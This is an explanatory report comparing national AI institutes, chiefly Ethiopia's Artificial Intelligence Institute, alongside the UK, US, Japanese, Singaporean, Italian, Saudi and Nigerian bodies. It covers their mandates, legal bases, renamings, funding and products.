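# National AI institutes compared: research, standards, safety testing and regulation, from Ethiopia to the UK, Japan and Singapore

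## What is a national AI institute, and how can two mandates be compared?

A national AI institute is a body that a government has created or designated to do national work on artificial intelligence (AI). Ethiopia, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom all have one, and the oldest of these four dates from 2020. Not all such bodies are called institutes. Governments have also used "centre", "office" and "taskforce", and some have assigned the work to an existing agency or university centre.

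The work of national AI institutes varies at least as much as their titles. One may train programmers, while another checks whether a chatbot will help someone make a chemical weapon. An institute's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a government has given it, in law or by a minister's decision.

### Four jobs

Most of what these bodies do falls under four jobs, and a single body may hold several.

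Research promotion means doing or funding AI research, training people and spreading the use of AI. The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute (EAII), for example, has the power to design AI research plans and to support joint work between the state and companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Council of Ministers Regulation No. 510/2022 establishing Artificial Intelligence Institute*.

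The second job is writing standards. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, measure or test something, and companies can ignore it unless a law refers to it. One task of the American centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

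Safety evaluation is structured testing of an AI system for dangerous abilities, failures and weak safeguards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the UK's institute has tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and whether users could get round the models' safeguards.

Regulation requires legal authority to demand information, forbid something, order changes or impose fines. The European Union's AI Office is the clearest case, though it is not national. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that the office can request information from companies that make AI models and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

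An evaluator that finds a model giving out dangerous chemistry information can tell the developer and warn ministers, but only a body with regulatory power can order the developer to fix it. Work on standards falls somewhere between evaluation and regulation. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means turning that text into a working rule, often an enforceable one. In 2024, only a few of the institutes they examined planned to set standards.

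Some mandates also include drafting national AI policy, which would ordinarily be a ministry's work. The EAII has that task too.

### A timeline, 2020–2026

- January 2020: Ethiopia's Council of Ministers decided to set up an AI research and development centre, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Pushes for Greater AI Hub*, a report by the Ethiopian News Agency.
- April 2022: Regulation 510/2022 came into force and replaced the centre with the EAII. The institute's director general, Worku Gachena, still gives 2020 as the founding year, as he did in a speech reported in UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod*.
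- June 2022: Singapore's Digital Trust Centre began with a set-up grant of S$50 million, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank's comparison from September 2024.
- April 2023: The UK announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.
- November 2023: The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the US announced an institute of its own.
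- February 2024: Japan established its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form a network of safety institutes, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, recount.
- February 2025: The British institute became the AI Security Institute, a change announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.
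- June 2025: The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
- December 2025: The network took "safety" out of its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed.
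- October 2026: The American centre had by now acquired its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

These dates reflect two different motives. Ethiopia acted for development reasons, almost three years before the launch of ChatGPT. CGTN Africa's *Ethiopia to establish AI research center* reported that the prime minister's office spoke of safeguarding the national interest through AI services and products, and of good conditions for startups. The safety institutes came out of worry about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Until Bletchley, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies only briefed officials on the risks of such models. At the summit they committed to independent testing,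 which required someone able to do it.

The two motives were never wholly separate, though. The British taskforce, the forerunner of all the safety institutes, was first given the job of speeding up the country's own AI capability. The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, promised help to "build and adopt" safe AI.

### The "first wave" of safety institutes

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government technical body that mainly evaluates advanced AI. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions that had an AISI or a similar body by October 2024: the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Singapore, Canada and France. They called the first three the "first wave" and described what they had in common.

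All three were governmental, which gave them money, standing and some leverage, since a company that refused to show its models voluntarily risked being forced to by the government later. They were also technical, built around researchers more than administrators, and worked only on the safety of advanced systems. None had regulatory power or "catch-all" responsibility (the typology's term) for AI in its country. Araujo and colleagues thought these limits were useful because a small expert body without power over companies or budgets could move fast and stay out of political fights, and because general AI policy was better left to a ministry or to several agencies.

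The first wave of institutes had three functions: research, standards and cooperation. They advanced the science of AI safety through their own research and by funding others. They used guidelines and protocols to influence how companies and governments behave, and they connected governments, industry and academia at home and abroad. Safety evaluation was part of all three functions, since tests are a subject of research, a basis for standards and something governments can share.

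"Research" has a narrower meaning here than in "research promotion". An institute that studies how to make advanced models safe may not aim to get farmers or hospitals to use AI, whereas Ethiopia's centre began with that aim. So it helps to know what each institute's research is for before putting the two in the same category.

The category rests on three cases. According to the typology itself, the British example heavily influenced all of them, so their shared features may owe as much to copying as to good design. The three also differed more in practice than on paper. By October 2024, only the UK had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The US had detailed plans, while Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development and intended to use tests built by others.

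Araujo and colleagues also guessed that a second wave of institutes might follow France in putting innovation beside safety, and that this style might appeal to more countries, particularly developing ones. They mentioned India, where the debate centred on health, education and farming. They added that, as of August 2024, there was too little information to analyse such a wave. Their guess was reasonable, but Ethiopia, a developing country, had already built an AI institute around innovation in 2020. It is not among their seven jurisdictions, presumably because its institute did not grow out of the Bletchley summit. The Ethiopian institute also has the kind of broad responsibility that the first wave avoided.

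### Why the name is a poor guide

The typology describes institutes as they were in 2024. Two of its three institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and their mandates sometimes changed with the names.

When the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work "won't change". He was mostly right about its core work, because the institute had been testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers well before the new name. But the same government announcement did change the mandate at the edges, adding a team on criminal misuse and ruling out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

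The American renaming of 2025 is harder to judge. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) called it a sign of a deeper change in national priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. The new list of tasks partly supports this view, since it includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. But the U.S. Department of Commerce also kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for dangerous capabilities, so the central job remained.

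The centre got its third name after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence", or SI, became the government's preferred term in official documents. The centre's six tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other change is that two references to a particular NIST laboratory are now references to NIST staff. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre now works on a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability.

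In a smaller American case, the remit changed along with the name. In May 2026 NIST changed the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with it, to the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that the remit was expanded to include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI.

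Names are also an unreliable guide when comparing institutes across countries. In 2024, Britain and Japan each had a body called the AI Safety Institute, but Britain's built tests while Japan's planned to use tests developed elsewhere. The EU's AI Office represents the EU among the safety institutes despite not having "safety" in its name, but CFG argued that it isn't really a safety institute because it was originally set up to implement a law.

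### Five questions to ask of a mandate

A better comparison starts with the instrument that created the body, which may be a law, a regulation, a decree or only a minister's announcement. Ethiopia's institute was created by a Council of Ministers regulation. Ministers recast the British institute in a speech in Munich and the American one in a press statement. A later minister can usually reverse such an announcement, so the instrument is a fair first indication of how durable a mandate is.

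Institutes also differ in whom they answer to. The EAII answers to the prime minister. Most of the others sit inside a host body, meaning a ministry, agency or university. The British institute is in the science and technology ministry, and the American one is in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Formal reporting lines don't always match the real ones. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's name and list of tasks would not have shown this. The reporting line is also somewhat unclear in Singapore. Mohanty and Bharadwaj place the Digital Trust Centre in Nanyang Technological University, while CFG lists a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, as its parent. Both can be true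 if the university houses the centre and the agency oversees it.

The third question is which of the four jobs the body has. The verbs in the founding text matter here, because "assisting" industry with a standard is a much smaller task than enforcing one. What the institute has produced is also useful evidence, since stated goals and visible actions can differ, as CFG warned. CFG's own table shows how unreliable the labels are. It gives "R&D" as the Japanese institute's only role, although Japan had said its institute would not do R&D.

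The fourth point of comparison is what the body can compel. Outside the EU, safety institutes have mostly depended on access that developers grant by voluntary agreement and may withdraw. The depth of access also matters. An institute may only be able to send a model questions and read the answers, or it may be able to examine the model's inner workings. It may see the model before or after the developer has finished tuning it. Variengien and Martinet argued that thorough evaluation may need more than the query access that companies had promised, and noted that the EU's office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access.

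Last, money and staff. The published figures look comparable and often aren't, because some are one-off grants, some are annual budgets and some cover several years:

| Body | Figure published in 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million | Initial investment, with yearly funding to continue until 2030 |
| US institute | $10 million | 2024/25 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up |
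| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years |
| Singapore's centre | S$50 million | Set-up grant of 2022 |

The British figure is the easiest to misread. Araujo and colleagues list it as "£100 million until 2030", or about £14 million a year if spread over seven years. But according to CFG, the government had promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding on top of that initial sum. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK.

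Staff figures are harder to find. In October 2024 the American institute had around a dozen people and the British one had dozens of researchers. The institutes compete with AI companies for staff, and the British one opened an office in San Francisco partly to be closer to the people it wanted to hire.

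## What is the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute charged with?

The EAII does research, builds software for courts and police, drafts national AI policy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out. It has no known power to give orders to companies.

### From research centre to institute

Ethiopia's Ministry of Education dates the founding of the original research centre to 5 May 2020, a few months after the Council of Ministers, Ethiopia's cabinet, decided to create it. Ethiopian Business Review's *Ethiopia to Establish Its First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Research Centre* placed it among Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's other technology projects of the time, including the country's first satellite and a deal with the Chinese company Alibaba on an electronic trade platform.

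The government then reorganised to lower running costs by cutting the number of federal institutions, which had reached 200, according to Addis Fortune's *Council Approves Establishment Structure for 11 Institutions* (2022). Parliament passed Proclamation 1263/2021, which lists the ministries and defines the types of federal body. The cabinet followed with regulations for individual agencies, including Regulation 510/2022, which turned the centre into the EAII, an autonomous federal body under the prime minister.

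Ethiopian regulations rank below proclamations because regulations are issued by the cabinet and proclamations are passed by parliament. The EAII therefore has a firmer legal basis than the British institute but a weaker one than a body created by parliament. The cabinet could presumably rewrite the EAII's mandate without a parliamentary vote.

### The powers in Regulation 510/2022

The account of the regulation given here rests on summaries, not on the gazette text, so some of the exact wording is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert has the shortest summary. The Direction générale du Trésor, the French treasury, gives a longer list of tasks in an undated note on AI in Ethiopia. The job site HarmeeJobs has another, which is a weak source, although its phrasing resembles that of a legal text. Put together, they give the EAII these tasks:

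- planning AI research, in line with national development goals
- supplying AI products and services that come out of research
- building and running national AI infrastructure
- training people to work in AI
- connecting the government with private companies
- drafting national AI policies, laws and regulatory frameworks, and monitoring their implementation
- writing guidelines on data sharing and standards of research ethics
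- supporting the security services and creating a national intelligence database

All three sources include drafting policy, so that task is fairly certain. The security task appears only in the French note, which makes at least one legal mistake. It says Ethiopia has no legal framework for personal data, yet it mentions an event from December 2024, five months after Ethiopia adopted a data protection law. The note also reports that security services in Addis Ababa use facial recognition with 2,600 cameras, but it does not connect that system with the EAII. The security task is plausible for a body under the prime minister, but it needs better evidence.

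The EAII's power to draft laws is also limited. It can write a bill, but the cabinet decides whether to send it to parliament, and parliament decides whether it becomes law.

The EAII gets its money from government allocations and from fees for its services. The fees allow it to act as a supplier to the rest of the government. A body that earns money from the systems it builds has a reason to want agencies to adopt them, which would create a conflict of interest if it also had to judge whether those systems were safe. The summaries do not give the EAII's budget or staff numbers, so it cannot be compared with the British and Singaporean institutes on either measure.

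### What the 2024 policy added

Ethiopia's AI institute existed for four years before the country adopted an AI policy. Consultations on the policy took three years, according to the French treasury. In June 2023 the Ministry of Innovation and Technology, not the EAII, announced that it was finishing the draft, according to FBC's *Ethiopia Finalizing National Policy on AI* (2023). The cabinet approved the policy on 27 June 2024, with immediate effect.

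The Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, gives the most detailed account of who does what under the policy. The policy makes the EAII the national coordinating body, responsible for implementation, developing standards and building capacity, which mostly means training. The clearest addition is the general responsibility for standards, since the regulation, as summarised, had charged the EAII with writing only research ethics standards.

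The policy does not make those standards binding, however, and its guidelines on fairness, explainability and human oversight are voluntary. It calls for impact assessments before high-risk uses of AI and leaves stricter rules to later, separate instruments for the sectors that need them. A policy of this kind sets priorities for government bodies but does not by itself create duties for a bank or a software company. Whether companies will have to meet the standards depends largely on whether the later instruments appear.

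The Ministry of Innovation and Technology kept two functions, policy oversight and coordination across ministries. The policy also provides for a national steering committee and involves regional governments. On paper, the EAII coordinates only the work on AI, but in practice these roles must be hard to separate, because most large public uses of AI belong to some ministry, such as health or agriculture. The reporting lines add to the difficulty, since the ministry oversees a policy implemented by the EAII, which answers to the prime minister rather than the minister.

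There is some evidence that overlapping mandates have slowed the development of AI rules. For a thesis at Addis Ababa University on AI and human rights, Bedada (2025) consulted the EAII and another state body, the Bio and Emerging Technology Institute, about the slow progress. Bedada identified overlapping mandates as one cause, along with limited capacity, poor collaboration with other sectors and a preference for innovation over regulation. The thesis does not rank these causes, so overlap may be a minor one.

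Most of the policy is about development. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists the policy's main areas as skills, infrastructure, data management, research, incentives, coordination between institutions and international cooperation. The policy includes plans for data centres and shared computing resources, and a commitment to support startups. It also identifies large gaps, including a shortage of skilled people and weak data governance. In 2024, the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked Ethiopia 119th of 193 countries in its index of governments' readiness for AI, which the French treasury cites.

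In July 2024, a month after the approval, the EAII announced that a strategy and operational plans for the policy were ready, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Gives Priority to Enhance National Capacity in AI* (2024).

### Powers that belong to other bodies

The strongest legal limits on AI in Ethiopia come from data protection law, which the EAII does not administer. Mondaq's *AI Personal Data Protection and Corporate Liability in Ethiopia* dates Parliament's Personal Data Protection Proclamation to 24 July 2024, less than a month after the AI policy. The authority it names is the Ethiopian Communications Authority, which organisations must notify within 72 hours if they suffer a personal data breach. Organisations must also keep locally collected data on servers in Ethiopia and get prior approval to send sensitive data abroad.

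One provision of the data protection law applies directly to AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they can ask for a human to intervene. If an algorithm rejected someone's loan application, they would have a claim under this law, while the AI policy would be of little use to them.

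Technology regulation also belongs to a separate body, the Ethiopian Technology Authority. The cabinet set it up under Regulation 507/2022, published in the Federal Negarit Gazette as the *Definition of Organization, Power and Duties of Ethiopian Technology Authority Regulation* (2022). The regulation is dated 20 April 2022, three days before the EAII's own regulation came into force. How far the authority's remit covers AI is less clear than its title suggests, but the cabinet called one body an authority and the other an institute in the same week, and the two titles have different meanings under Ethiopian law.

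The Information Network Security Administration (INSA) is responsible for Ethiopia's cybersecurity. It drafts cybersecurity laws, leads the prevention and investigation of cybercrime, and serves as the country's cyber command. If someone used an AI system for hacking, the case would therefore concern INSA at least as much as the EAII.

This division may change. In September 2026 the cabinet sent two relevant bills to the House of Peoples' Representatives (HPR), the chamber that passes laws, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia: Council of Ministers Refers Key Bills to HPR* (2026). One sets out the powers of federal executive bodies again after the 2026 elections, as Proclamation 1263/2021 did for the previous term, and could change the EAII's place in the executive. The other deals with data governance. Its aims include control over national data, systems that can exchange information across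 government, and more AI research, and it could change who decides what data the EAII can use.

### Is the EAII a regulator?

Sources disagree about the role of the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute (EAII). The University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI*, an account of a legal scholar's visit, calls it "the national regulatory body of AI", while the Blavatnik School calls it a coordinating body. The difference matters to companies because a regulator can fine them.

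Ethiopian law offers an unusually direct test, because it assigns titles to federal bodies according to what they do. The definitions are in the Federal Negarit Gazette's *Definition of Powers and Duties of the Executive Organs Proclamation* (2022), the published text of Proclamation 1263/2021:

| Title | Main functions in the proclamation |
|---|---|
| Ministry | Formulates policy for a sector, oversees its implementation, regulates through standards and licences |
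| Commission | Coordinates executive bodies, formulates policy and oversees its implementation |
| Authority | Regulates, issues standards, ensures compliance, grants licences |
| Institute | Focuses on training, study and research, and consulting |

By these definitions, an institute is not a regulator, so the EAII's title is good but not conclusive evidence that it doesn't regulate. The EAII also drafts policy and coordinates other bodies, which under the proclamation is work for a commission, and it answers to the prime minister, as a commission may. The cabinet evidently did not feel bound to limit an institute to training, research and consulting, and it could in principle have given the EAII regulatory powers as well.

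The institute's listed powers suggest that it is not a regulator. None of the summaries of Regulation 510/2022 mentions a power to license AI systems, inspect companies, demand information, ban a product or impose a fine. The closest is the task of monitoring how policies and laws are implemented, but monitoring is not regulatory power without a penalty for those who ignore it. The full text may include a power to punish companies, but it would be strange for every summary to omit it.

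Worku Gachena, the institute's head, called it the body legally mandated to lead AI research, development and implementation, according to allAfrica. He does not describe it as a regulator either. ENA's *Ethiopia Delivers on AI Potential, Paves the Way for African Innovation* quotes him as saying at an AI expo that Ethiopia had taken a different path "rather than begin with regulation".

So the Oxford description is more accurate. The Leeds account probably uses "regulatory" in the looser, everyday sense that includes writing rules someone else enforces, since the same sentence mentions the EAII's mandate to lead the development of AI laws and policies.

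The EAII has been drafting an AI law. During the visit, Yilma met its director of legal and policy affairs, Hana Teshome, and commented on the draft. The drafting team promised to incorporate his comments before sending the bill to the relevant government department for adoption. The Leeds page is undated, but the trip ran from late December to early January and came after he published a book in 2025, which suggests the winter of 2025–26.

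The bill had not changed the legal position by July 2026, when the Blavatnik School still described Ethiopia's AI rules as a policy backed by general laws on data, computer crime and electronic transactions. The data bill that went to parliament in September was a separate measure. The EAII's future role depends on what the AI bill would let it do, which the Leeds account does not describe. If the bill makes the EAII its enforcer, the institute will regulate a field in which it also sells services. If the bill names another body, such as the Technology Authority, the EAII will remain a drafter and coordinator.

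### What the institute builds

The EAII's best-documented products are for courts and policing. This may reflect the documentation more than the institute's priorities, since the Oxford survey covers only criminal justice.

The largest is the Smart Court System, which the Federal Supreme Court introduced with the EAII in January 2024. It transcribes hearings as they happen, without a typist. It also supports virtual hearings and has a chatbot that answers questions about court services and helps people track cases and check appointments. By the end of 2025 the system covered 24 federal branches, and the government plans to extend it to regional courts.

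In 2024 the Supreme Court of Oromia, the country's largest region, announced a related tool for transcribing hearings in Afaan Oromo, the region's main language. The survey names the partner as the "Ethiopian AI System", almost certainly a mistake for the institute. This kind of language work is a reasonable use of public money, because courts need transcription tools that work in the languages people speak there, and commercial developers have less reason to invest in languages whose speakers have little money to spend.

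The survey gives no error rates for either transcription system, so it is hard to tell how well they work. A wrong word in a court record can affect an appeal. As of July 2026, Ethiopia had neither public guidelines nor mandatory training for judges on using AI.

The EAII and the Ethiopian Federal Police also developed a mobile app, which launched in May 2024. People can use it to report crimes, upload photos, videos and documents, share their location, ask for help and follow the progress of a report. Two years after the launch, it was operating in Addis Ababa. None of these features requires AI, so the app is better evidence that the EAII builds software for the state than that it does advanced AI research. Ethiopia's unstaffed "smart" police stations, which the prime minister launched in February 2026, are sometimes mentioned alongside the app, but the survey does not attribute them to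 the EAII.

Outside criminal justice, the institute signed a memorandum with the city of Addis Ababa in November 2024, planning to work together to modernise the civil registry, according to the French treasury.

Several other achievements are known only from government statements. In November 2025, Abiy credited the EAII with a patented tool for detecting breast cancer and a patented system for identifying diseases in coffee plants, according to *Ethiopian AI Institute Becoming Africa's Most Visible, Influential Institute, PM Abiy Says* (2025), from the state news agency ENA. A patent, if granted, would show that an examiner accepted an invention as new, but not that it works in a clinic or on a farm, or that anyone uses it. The prime minister's claim that the EAII is among the most influential AI institutes in Africa is not independent evidence either, because the institute reports to him.

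He made these remarks at a ceremony for the institute's new headquarters, the state broadcaster's former building. He also praised a newly opened AI Startup Center where people can present and develop ideas, according to ENA's *Artificial Intelligence Institute Expanding Roles Across Health, Agriculture and Services*. The number of companies started there would be a useful measure of the center, but it is too early to expect many.

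A second facility is easier to confirm because it has outside partners. The AI University Innovation Pod, or AI UniPod, opened in the headquarters on 16 February 2026. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set it up with the EAII and Addis Ababa University as part of timbuktoo, an African network of such centres. It is meant to bring together researchers, companies, officials and young inventors. In November 2026, Ethiopia also launched a residency in Addis Ababa for 51 AI innovators from 12 African countries (Whitehead, 2026, *Ethiopia Hosts Pan-African AI Residency for 51 Innovators*).

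Other partnerships were still under discussion. In August 2026, Russia was seeking cooperation on research, training and technology transfer, according to *Russia Courts Ethiopia's AI Institute* (Whitehead, 2026). In October, a World Health Organization delegation met with the EAII to discuss using AI in health, but the two sides had not signed an agreement, according to *WHO Explores AI-for-Health Partnership With Ethiopia's AI Institute* (Whitehead, 2026).

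The EAII is prominent partly because there is little other AI activity in Ethiopia. *AI in Ethiopia* (2025), a report by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, found that the government drives most AI activity in the country and that private investment is limited. Exceptions include iCog Labs, a private company in Addis Ababa that worked on the programming of the humanoid robot Sophia, and several Ethiopian services that now offer chatbots for legal questions. But a court that wants a transcription system in a local language has few suppliers to choose from, and the EAII is the obvious choice.

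### The new AI university

The EAII's mandate includes training, where it may soon have a rival. In early 2026 the cabinet approved the Medemer University of Artificial Intelligence, named after Abiy's political philosophy of "medemer", roughly "coming together". StockMarket.et's *Ethiopia Establishes AI University, Approves Major Loan Agreements and New Tourism Policy* (2026) dates the decision to a Friday, which would be 27 February. Shega's *Ethiopia Approves Regulation to Establish Artificial Intelligence University* (2026) reported it on 2 March.

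The university is to be an autonomous institution that trains AI researchers and specialists, according to iAfrica. Its legal basis is Proclamation 1294/2015 (dated by the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven to eight years behind the Gregorian), which provides for autonomous universities. The EAII has a different legal basis, so the university appears to be a separate body, not the institute's teaching arm.

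The EAII and the university will probably need each other, because the EAII needs skilled staff, whom the policy describes as scarce, and the university will need researchers who can teach and real projects for its students. A sensible division would be for the university to offer degrees while the institute runs short courses and does applied work. Addis Ababa University, which already has a master's programme in AI and is a partner in the UniPod, would also need a role.

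The cabinet authorised the university to begin operating immediately, but the approval did not mean that teaching could start at once. In late October 2026 Abiy told a Russia–Africa summit that Ethiopia "is establishing" the university and invited Russian institutions to join its teaching and research, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia: PM Abiy Invites Russian Institutions to Partner With Ethiopia's AI University* (2026).

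## Which other governments created institutes to research and promote AI?

Italy, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria all have institutes that research AI or promote its use, which is also the oldest part of the EAII's work. The Italian institute works for manufacturers, and the Nigerian one belongs to a government technology agency. The Saudi one serves all member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Other governments, such as Egypt's, have instead set up councils that steer AI policy and leave the research to others.

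### Italy's institute for industry

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin began as a car research centre. In 2021 the Italian government created a foundation to promote innovation in the automotive sector through a decree-law, which parliament must convert into ordinary law. The original article, in AI4I's *Decreto Legge 25 maggio 2021, n. 73* (2024), covers manufacturing for the car and aerospace industries and mentions AI only as a method. Lawmakers had rewritten the article by September 2025. The new version, in AI4I's *Decreto-legge 25 maggio 2021, n.73* (2025), makes the foundation a research institute on AI for industry and no longer mentions cars.

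The foundation's mandate changed more in four years than the British institute's did with its new name, even though a law is usually harder to change than a minister's announcement. This is probably because the foundation had done so little that nobody had much existing work to protect. The prime minister approved its statute only in January 2024, according to AI4I's *Bilancio 2024* (2025), and its first year of operation was 2025.

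The 2021 article required the foundation to spend most of its state funding on programmes open to outside scientists, and to give researchers from universities and public institutes the main use of its facilities. A decree-law of June 2025 repealed both requirements. AI4I can now more easily spend the money on its own laboratories, though this may make it compete more with the universities. It still depends on them for junior staff, and has signed agreements with the polytechnics of Turin and Milan, among others.

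AI4I is a foundation under private law, so it can recruit much as a company does. Its first call for laboratory heads drew more than 150 applications, and the first three people it hired all came from abroad. The state still keeps control. Three ministries (economy, universities and research, and enterprise) and the digital department of the prime minister's office supervise the institute. Under its statute (AI4I, 2024), the prime minister appoints the president and the rest of the supervisory board by decree, on the ministries' proposal. AI4I must report on its work every two years, and the report goes to parliament.

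The law authorises €20 million a year, although the state set the amount for 2025 at €18 million. AI4I spent much less than that. Its annual accounts, *Bilancio 2025* (2026), put operating costs at about €3.3 million, with €27.1 million held in the state treasury at the end of the year. The institute had 22 people, equivalent to 12.6 full-time posts. Only four worked in research and development, together filling less than one full-time post, presumably because they joined late in the year. The €20 million is therefore a poor measure of how much research AI4I did. A good part of the reserve will probably go towards a supercomputer, for which the institute has signed contracts worth €11.8 million, including hosting and maintenance.

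The first three laboratories work on designing materials with AI, on AI security, and on combining machine learning with physics for use in factories. AI4I expected to have ten laboratories by the end of March 2026. It also runs a marketplace that introduces suppliers of AI tools to companies that might buy them. About 90 suppliers had joined by the end of 2025, but it had led to only about ten introductions.

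When AI4I wrote its first strategic plan, it studied applied-research bodies abroad, including Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and the Vector Institute, one of Canada's three AI research institutes. AI4I is a fairly conventional institute, since Europe has for decades had institutes that do research for industry, and AI4I is one that specializes in AI.

AI4I has no formal role in making national policy. A committee of ministers approves Italy's AI strategy at least every two years, under a rule cited in a decree by the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). The same rule refers to national AI authorities, which are separate from AI4I.

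### Saudi Arabia's centre under UNESCO's auspices

The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) is in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Saudipedia's *International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE)* (2024) dates the decision to establish it to 25 July 2023. That November, UNESCO's General Conference made it a "Category 2" centre, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023). UNESCO uses these centres, of which there are more than 100 worldwide, for research, policy advice and training.

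The Saudi cabinet approved the centre's statute only on 4 August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). Saudipedia had described ICAIRE as legally independent two years earlier, so the statute probably added detail to a status the centre already had.

The official gazette then published the 23-article statute. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center* summarises the four areas of work as supporting research and development, encouraging discussion of AI ethics, making recommendations and building capacity. The centre can also give technical advice, publish reports and sign agreements with foreign organisations.

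ICAIRE is the least national of the three institutes. Its activities cover all UNESCO member states, and it can open branches abroad. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* calls it a "soft power play", meant to influence how the world governs AI and to raise Saudi Arabia's standing. That seems right, since a government that mainly wanted to help its own companies would be unlikely to give a centre such an international remit. One of ICAIRE's programmes builds women's AI skills worldwide, and another helps Arabic-speaking countries in North Africa develop AI in Arabic. Both are closer to promotion than to laboratory research.

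The statute gives the centre financial and administrative independence, but the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) remains closely involved with it. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, led the Saudi side when UNESCO granted the centre its status. When he welcomed the statute in 2026, he said SDAIA worked closely with ICAIRE on its goals. The centre's independence in practice will depend partly on who funds it. It can accept donations, grants and endowments, and it can charge for services, as the EAII does. It is unclear how much the Saudi state contributes.

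### Nigeria's centre inside a technology agency

Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) is the closest of the three to the EAII in age. It opened in Abuja on 13 November 2020, about six months after Ethiopia's original research centre. It is still part of the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which belongs to the communications ministry, whereas the Ethiopian centre became a separate federal body.

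NCAIR describes itself as one of NITDA's "special purpose vehicles", which here seems to mean a unit that the agency built for a particular job, rather than a separate company set up for one project, as the term usually means in business. According to Viewpoint Nigeria, NITDA's director general presented the centre at its opening as one of the development programmes under the agency's existing mandate. If NCAIR has no law or regulation of its own, it has the weakest legal basis of the three, and NITDA could presumably merge or close it without asking the cabinet.

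The centre works on AI, robotics, drones and connected devices, and has a workshop for making prototypes. NITDA's *National Center for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also lists consultancy and the development of "high-tech products and services" among the centre's activities, so NCAIR, like the EAII, is supposed to build technology as well as study it.

Its known resources are modest. Technology Times reported that the ministry listed access to more than 2,500 virtual CPUs and a petabyte of storage under a plan backed by the American company Cisco. A virtual CPU is a share of an ordinary processor, and a dozen or so large servers could supply that many. This is enough for data analysis and small models, but developers train large language models on far greater numbers of specialised chips.

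NCAIR has more influence on policy than its place in the hierarchy suggests. Its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) credits the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, with "conceptualisation" and the centre's director, Olubunmi Ajala, with "modelling". It also lists 151 contributors, including staff from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Huawei. The centre was originally meant to do research and put it to practical use, but NCAIR's own profile on a site for sharing AI models includes policy among its activities. Unlike the EAII, NCAIR seems to have drifted into policy work, probably because the government had few other AI specialists to ask.

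### Councils that steer, and agencies that do more

An institute has its own staff, who do research, train people or build products. A steering council is made up mostly of people with other jobs, such as ministers, officials and professors, who meet to set priorities and check whether ministries follow them.

A council usually can't test for itself whether a medical AI system works, but a health minister who sits on it can stop the ministry from buying the system. An institute could run the test but might have no way of making the ministry act on the result. Councils are also cheap because they need few staff of their own.

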